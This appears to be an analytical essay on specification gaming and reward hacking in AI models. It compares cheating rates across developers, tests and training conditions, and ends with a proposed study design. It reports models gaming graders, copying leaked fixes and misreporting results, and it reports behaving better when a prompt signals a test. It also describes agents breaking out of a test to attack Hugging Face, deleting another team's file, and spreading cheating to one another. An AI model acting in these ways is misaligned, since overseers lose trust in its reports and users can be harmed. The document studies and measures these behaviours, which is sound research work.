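*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour in eight settings, only three of which involve programming. In one, a customer-service model should send every customer a link for rating its work, and it games the rating if it withholds the link more often from angry customers. In another, the file for one of the tasks is blank, and the model games a loose checker if it makes up an answer. Every model gamed most of the settings at least occasionally. xAI's Grok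 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

The same researchers compared four pairs of open models, each pair from a different developer, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the later model gamed the settings more often, with increases of 32% to 170%. Rates roughly quadrupled on average in the programming settings and rose by 43% in the others. The consistency across developers suggests that the training method matters regardless of a company's culture.

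Developers may still be responsible, since they decide how much reinforcement learning to do and on which tasks. A company eager for high benchmark scores might do more of it, on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. That eagerness would then lead to cheating through the added reinforcement learning, and a study that compared only companies with equal amounts would miss the effect.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say that without access to the companies' training, they can't tell how much of the gaming comes from cheats that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produces. But they cite Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 special-cased programming problems at least partly because its training had rewarded special-casing.

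### Different models, same lessons

Two models can also respond differently to the same training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this in *Investigating reward hacking*, using programming problems with deliberately flawed graders. The researchers trained open models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and Alibaba's Qwen 3 family on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds.

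When the prompt asked for exploits, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat, but only GPT-OSS had developed a strong tendency to do so unprompted.

This is the closest any of the comparisons comes to finding a predisposition, and the predisposition is in the model. It could come from the model's pretraining text, or from later training unrelated to anyone's attachment to scores. It may not hold for a developer's other models. The smaller Qwen models EleutherAI used were slow to learn cheating through reinforcement learning, but the Qwen Team's Qwen-Turbo, when trained without a monitor, learned to use a shortcut to pass in more than a quarter of its attempts.

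### Cursor's audit

Cursor, which trains its own coding model, Composer, checked how often a model copies existing fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench Pro. An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which had passed. Jain reports that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and less often from the project's saved history.

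Cursor then removed the history, allowed internet access only to sites that supply software packages, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, lost less than a point.

The retrieved fixes made up about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points. It could therefore solve roughly three-quarters of those problems by itself, about the same proportion as IQuest-Coder. Copying raised its score by those 14 points, which is less than the 63% copying rate might suggest.

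A drop in points is a poor way to compare companies, because a weaker model has more failures that a copied fix could turn into passes. The last column of the table therefore divides the drop by the share of problems the model failed under the strict conditions. The figures are for SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Ordinary score | Strict score | Drop in points | Drop as a share of strict failures |
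|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 51% |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.5% | 74.4% | 5.2 | 20% |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | 1% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 27% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 | 15% |

On SWE-bench Pro, where Composer had the largest drop, the same calculation gives 45% for Composer and 52% for Opus 4.8, so Cursor's model does not stand out once we account for its lower ability. Opus 4.8, however, goes from 20% to 51% on the Multilingual benchmark when the user raises its effort setting. The calculation assumes that the strict conditions remove only answers, but losing the web may also remove documentation that a model could fairly use.

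Cursor's conduct counts against the idea that companies that mistake benchmark scores for ability have the models that cheat most. The company published a result in which its own model's score dropped the most, and Jain writes that Cursor doesn't treat Composer's ordinary SWE-bench Pro score as reliable. Cursor has something to gain from doubts about public benchmarks, because it promotes a private one, CursorBench, but a company that mistook the score for ability probably wouldn't have run the audit.

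Yet when Gui blocked the network, Opus 4.8 hardly looked for leaked answers, unlike nearly all the other models. Two testers who each used only one of these set-ups would have drawn opposite conclusions about Anthropic.

### The ranking of December 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing cheating rates on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. The table shows a selection of the results.

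| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could easily be luck, but the difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large to be luck.

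Gray Swan also counts failures other than gaming a grader. In one scenario Faisal describes, the user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent could make that serious mistake even with no test to pass, so the tracker's figures combine reward hacking with general recklessness.

The company says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers.

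These results don't rank companies consistently. The cheating rates of Google's models differ by a factor of nearly eight. OpenAI now ranks best, but o3 had the second-highest cheating rate in Thaman's tests, and GPT-5 often cheated in ImpossibleBench. Grok's maker does badly in both studies that include it, but two studies are too few to tell whether this is a lasting trait of the company or a coincidence.

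### One company over time

Anthropic has the longest public record, but judging whether its models have become more honest means combining tests that measure different things. The newest test is from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative post based on a couple of days' work soon after the model's release in November. Each row of the table compares two Claude models on one test.

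| Test and measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman: rate of cheating | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0% |
| Jain: points lost on SWE-bench Multilingual under strict conditions | Opus 4.6, 0.3 | Opus 4.8, 9.1 |
| Gray Swan: runs with cheating | Opus 5, 14.1% | Opus 5.5, 4.1% |
| peralice: runs with a shortcut in one environment | Fable 5.1, 57% | Fable 5.2, 34% |

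Cheating fell, rose and fell again across the rows, but the rows may not be comparable. Thaman's agents had no network access, so they couldn't look up fixes online, which is how most of the copying in Cursor's audit happened. Claude models could have stopped tampering with graders while getting better at finding answers on the web over the same months.

A fixed attitude toward scores can't by itself explain a cheating rate that rises and falls. Anthropic would have had to care less about scores, then more, then less again, and nothing in these tests suggests that it did. Several specific causes are more plausible, such as exploitable training tasks that the developer later found and fixed, though outsiders can't check this.

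Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark that peralice helps to develop, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. The two models tied in Gray Swan's ranking. peralice then chose an environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line at the start of the prompt explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

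So Fable 5.2 can behave better when it recognizes a test, and some of its scores elsewhere may be low for that reason. In a few runs that looked like false alarms, peralice found on closer reading that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. The model also cheated on a flawed task from another benchmark, though nobody had designed the task as a trap. peralice concludes that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

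### Why the rates might have fallen

OpenAI and Anthropic still compete on benchmarks, yet their models have the seven best places in Gray Swan's ranking. These results count strongly against the idea that a company that competes for high scores will inevitably build models that cheat to get them.

They count much less against an explanation based on incentives. While nobody measured cheating, a company lost nothing by releasing a model that cheated. In 2026, releasing such a model began to harm the company. Cursor published its audit in June. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five had cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The same month, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI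 models, while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. After that, even a developer that cared only about its market position had good reason to reduce cheating.

Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that, through this incentive, the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as ability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But the tracker did not cause the low rates it reports, because the companies had trained those models before it appeared.

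Developers can tune their models to a published cheating rate, as they can to any other score. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a model "safer than its predecessor" is one that did better on a set of tests someone built. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and says it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game the alignment tests. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which should stop developers from training on them directly, but developers can still build similar scenarios and train on those. That wouldn't necessarily be wrong if the model learned not to cheat rather than to recognize tests for cheating.

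The three explanations predict different things. If developers repaired their training, cheating should fall as much in ordinary use as in tests. If they responded to publicity, it should fall fastest in the forms that outsiders measure. If models learned to recognise tests, it should fall in tests and hardly at all elsewhere. The experiment with one added line at least partly supports the third explanation for Fable 5.2, whose cheating fell sharply when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. But without that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate was 34%, well below Fable 5.1's 57%, so some of the improvement may be real.

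Companies could settle much of this from their own records. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of models during training and internal use alongside its fixed tests. Records from that monitoring would show whether a model that cheats in 1% of test runs also cheats in 1% of its daily work.

### Other things that change the rate

Test conditions can affect cheating as much as the choice of company does. Thaman made harder versions of the same tasks, which kept the same shortcuts but took about twice as many commands to solve honestly. Cheating rates rose for all 13 models. Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, a rise small enough to be chance, and o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%. So if a test is easier for one company's models than for another's, the first company will look more honest.

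Weak security has a large effect too. When Thaman protected the grading files and checked each step more strictly, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost exactly as many tasks as before.

Prompts don't affect every company's models alike. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added an instruction telling models what to do if a task was impossible. This sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models but left the others unchanged or slightly worse, so a tester who includes such an instruction will get a different ranking from one who leaves it out. All the models they tested at both high and low effort settings gamed more at high effort on average, most clearly OpenAI's.

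Whether a model cheats may depend most on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models and able to read one another's submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated once they had seen a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This 42-point difference is three times the largest difference between any two models on Thaman's standard tasks.

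Even under identical conditions, a single set-up might happen to elicit more cheating from one company's models than from another's. Anthropic warns on its alignment research blog that rates may differ across models partly because the testers did not find the version of the set-up most likely to make each model fail.

### How to test the link

None of these comparisons measured how attached a developer is to its scores. A study that did would need to measure attachment separately from cheating, and the people rating attachment should not know how often each developer's models cheat.

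Public behaviour gives some evidence of attachment. Raters could record whether a company publishes scores from runs in which the model had no access to the answers, whether it reads a sample of its passing runs before announcing a record, and whether it corrects a score before outsiders complain. But incentives and oversights could produce the same behaviour. Researchers could test attachment more directly by showing employees two versions of a model, one with the higher benchmark score and the other with better results on hidden tests, and asking which they would release and why. The employees would have to answer in confidence, since they would know which answer is considered respectable.

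To measure cheating, the researchers could do the following:

1. Choose problems that each model solves honestly about half the time, so that all have similar reasons to cheat.
2. Include some problems with faulty tests, where honest work fails.
3. Run every model with several prompts, at more than one effort setting, and with and without a line saying that it is in a benchmark.
4. Detect cheats with hidden tests, checks for edited test files and a language-model judge, as *EvilGenie* does, and have people review a sample of all the runs.
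5. Report how often each model cheats on the problems it can't solve, as well as its overall rate.

The small number of companies is a harder problem. Suppose the study ranks six developers by attachment and again by cheating. The usual measure of agreement, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0.89 if they differ by two separate swaps of neighbours. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders for the second ranking agree that closely or better, so chance alone would produce such agreement 1.7% of the time, or 3.3% counting equally strong disagreement. The next possible value is 0.83. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, 5.8% of the time, just over the customary limit of 5%.

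With six developers, the correlation would therefore have to be almost perfect to count as significant, and a non-significant result would prove very little. The study would need about thirty developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Fewer than thirty companies build frontier models, but the study could reach that number by including makers of smaller open models. Testing ten models from each of the six companies would measure each company's rate more precisely, but the sample size for the correlation would still be six.

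An experiment inside a single company would avoid this problem. The company could give several pairs of teams the same starting model, training tasks and computing budget. In each pair, it would judge one team by its public benchmark score and the other by hidden tests and an audit of its passing runs. Outside testers who did not know which team had trained which model would then measure cheating on new tasks. If the teams judged by the public score produced models that cheated more, that would be direct evidence that how a company judges its staff affects how its models behave. To learn whether attitudes matter as well as incentives, the company could then judge every team by the hidden tests and see whether the teams previously judged by the public score still trusted it.
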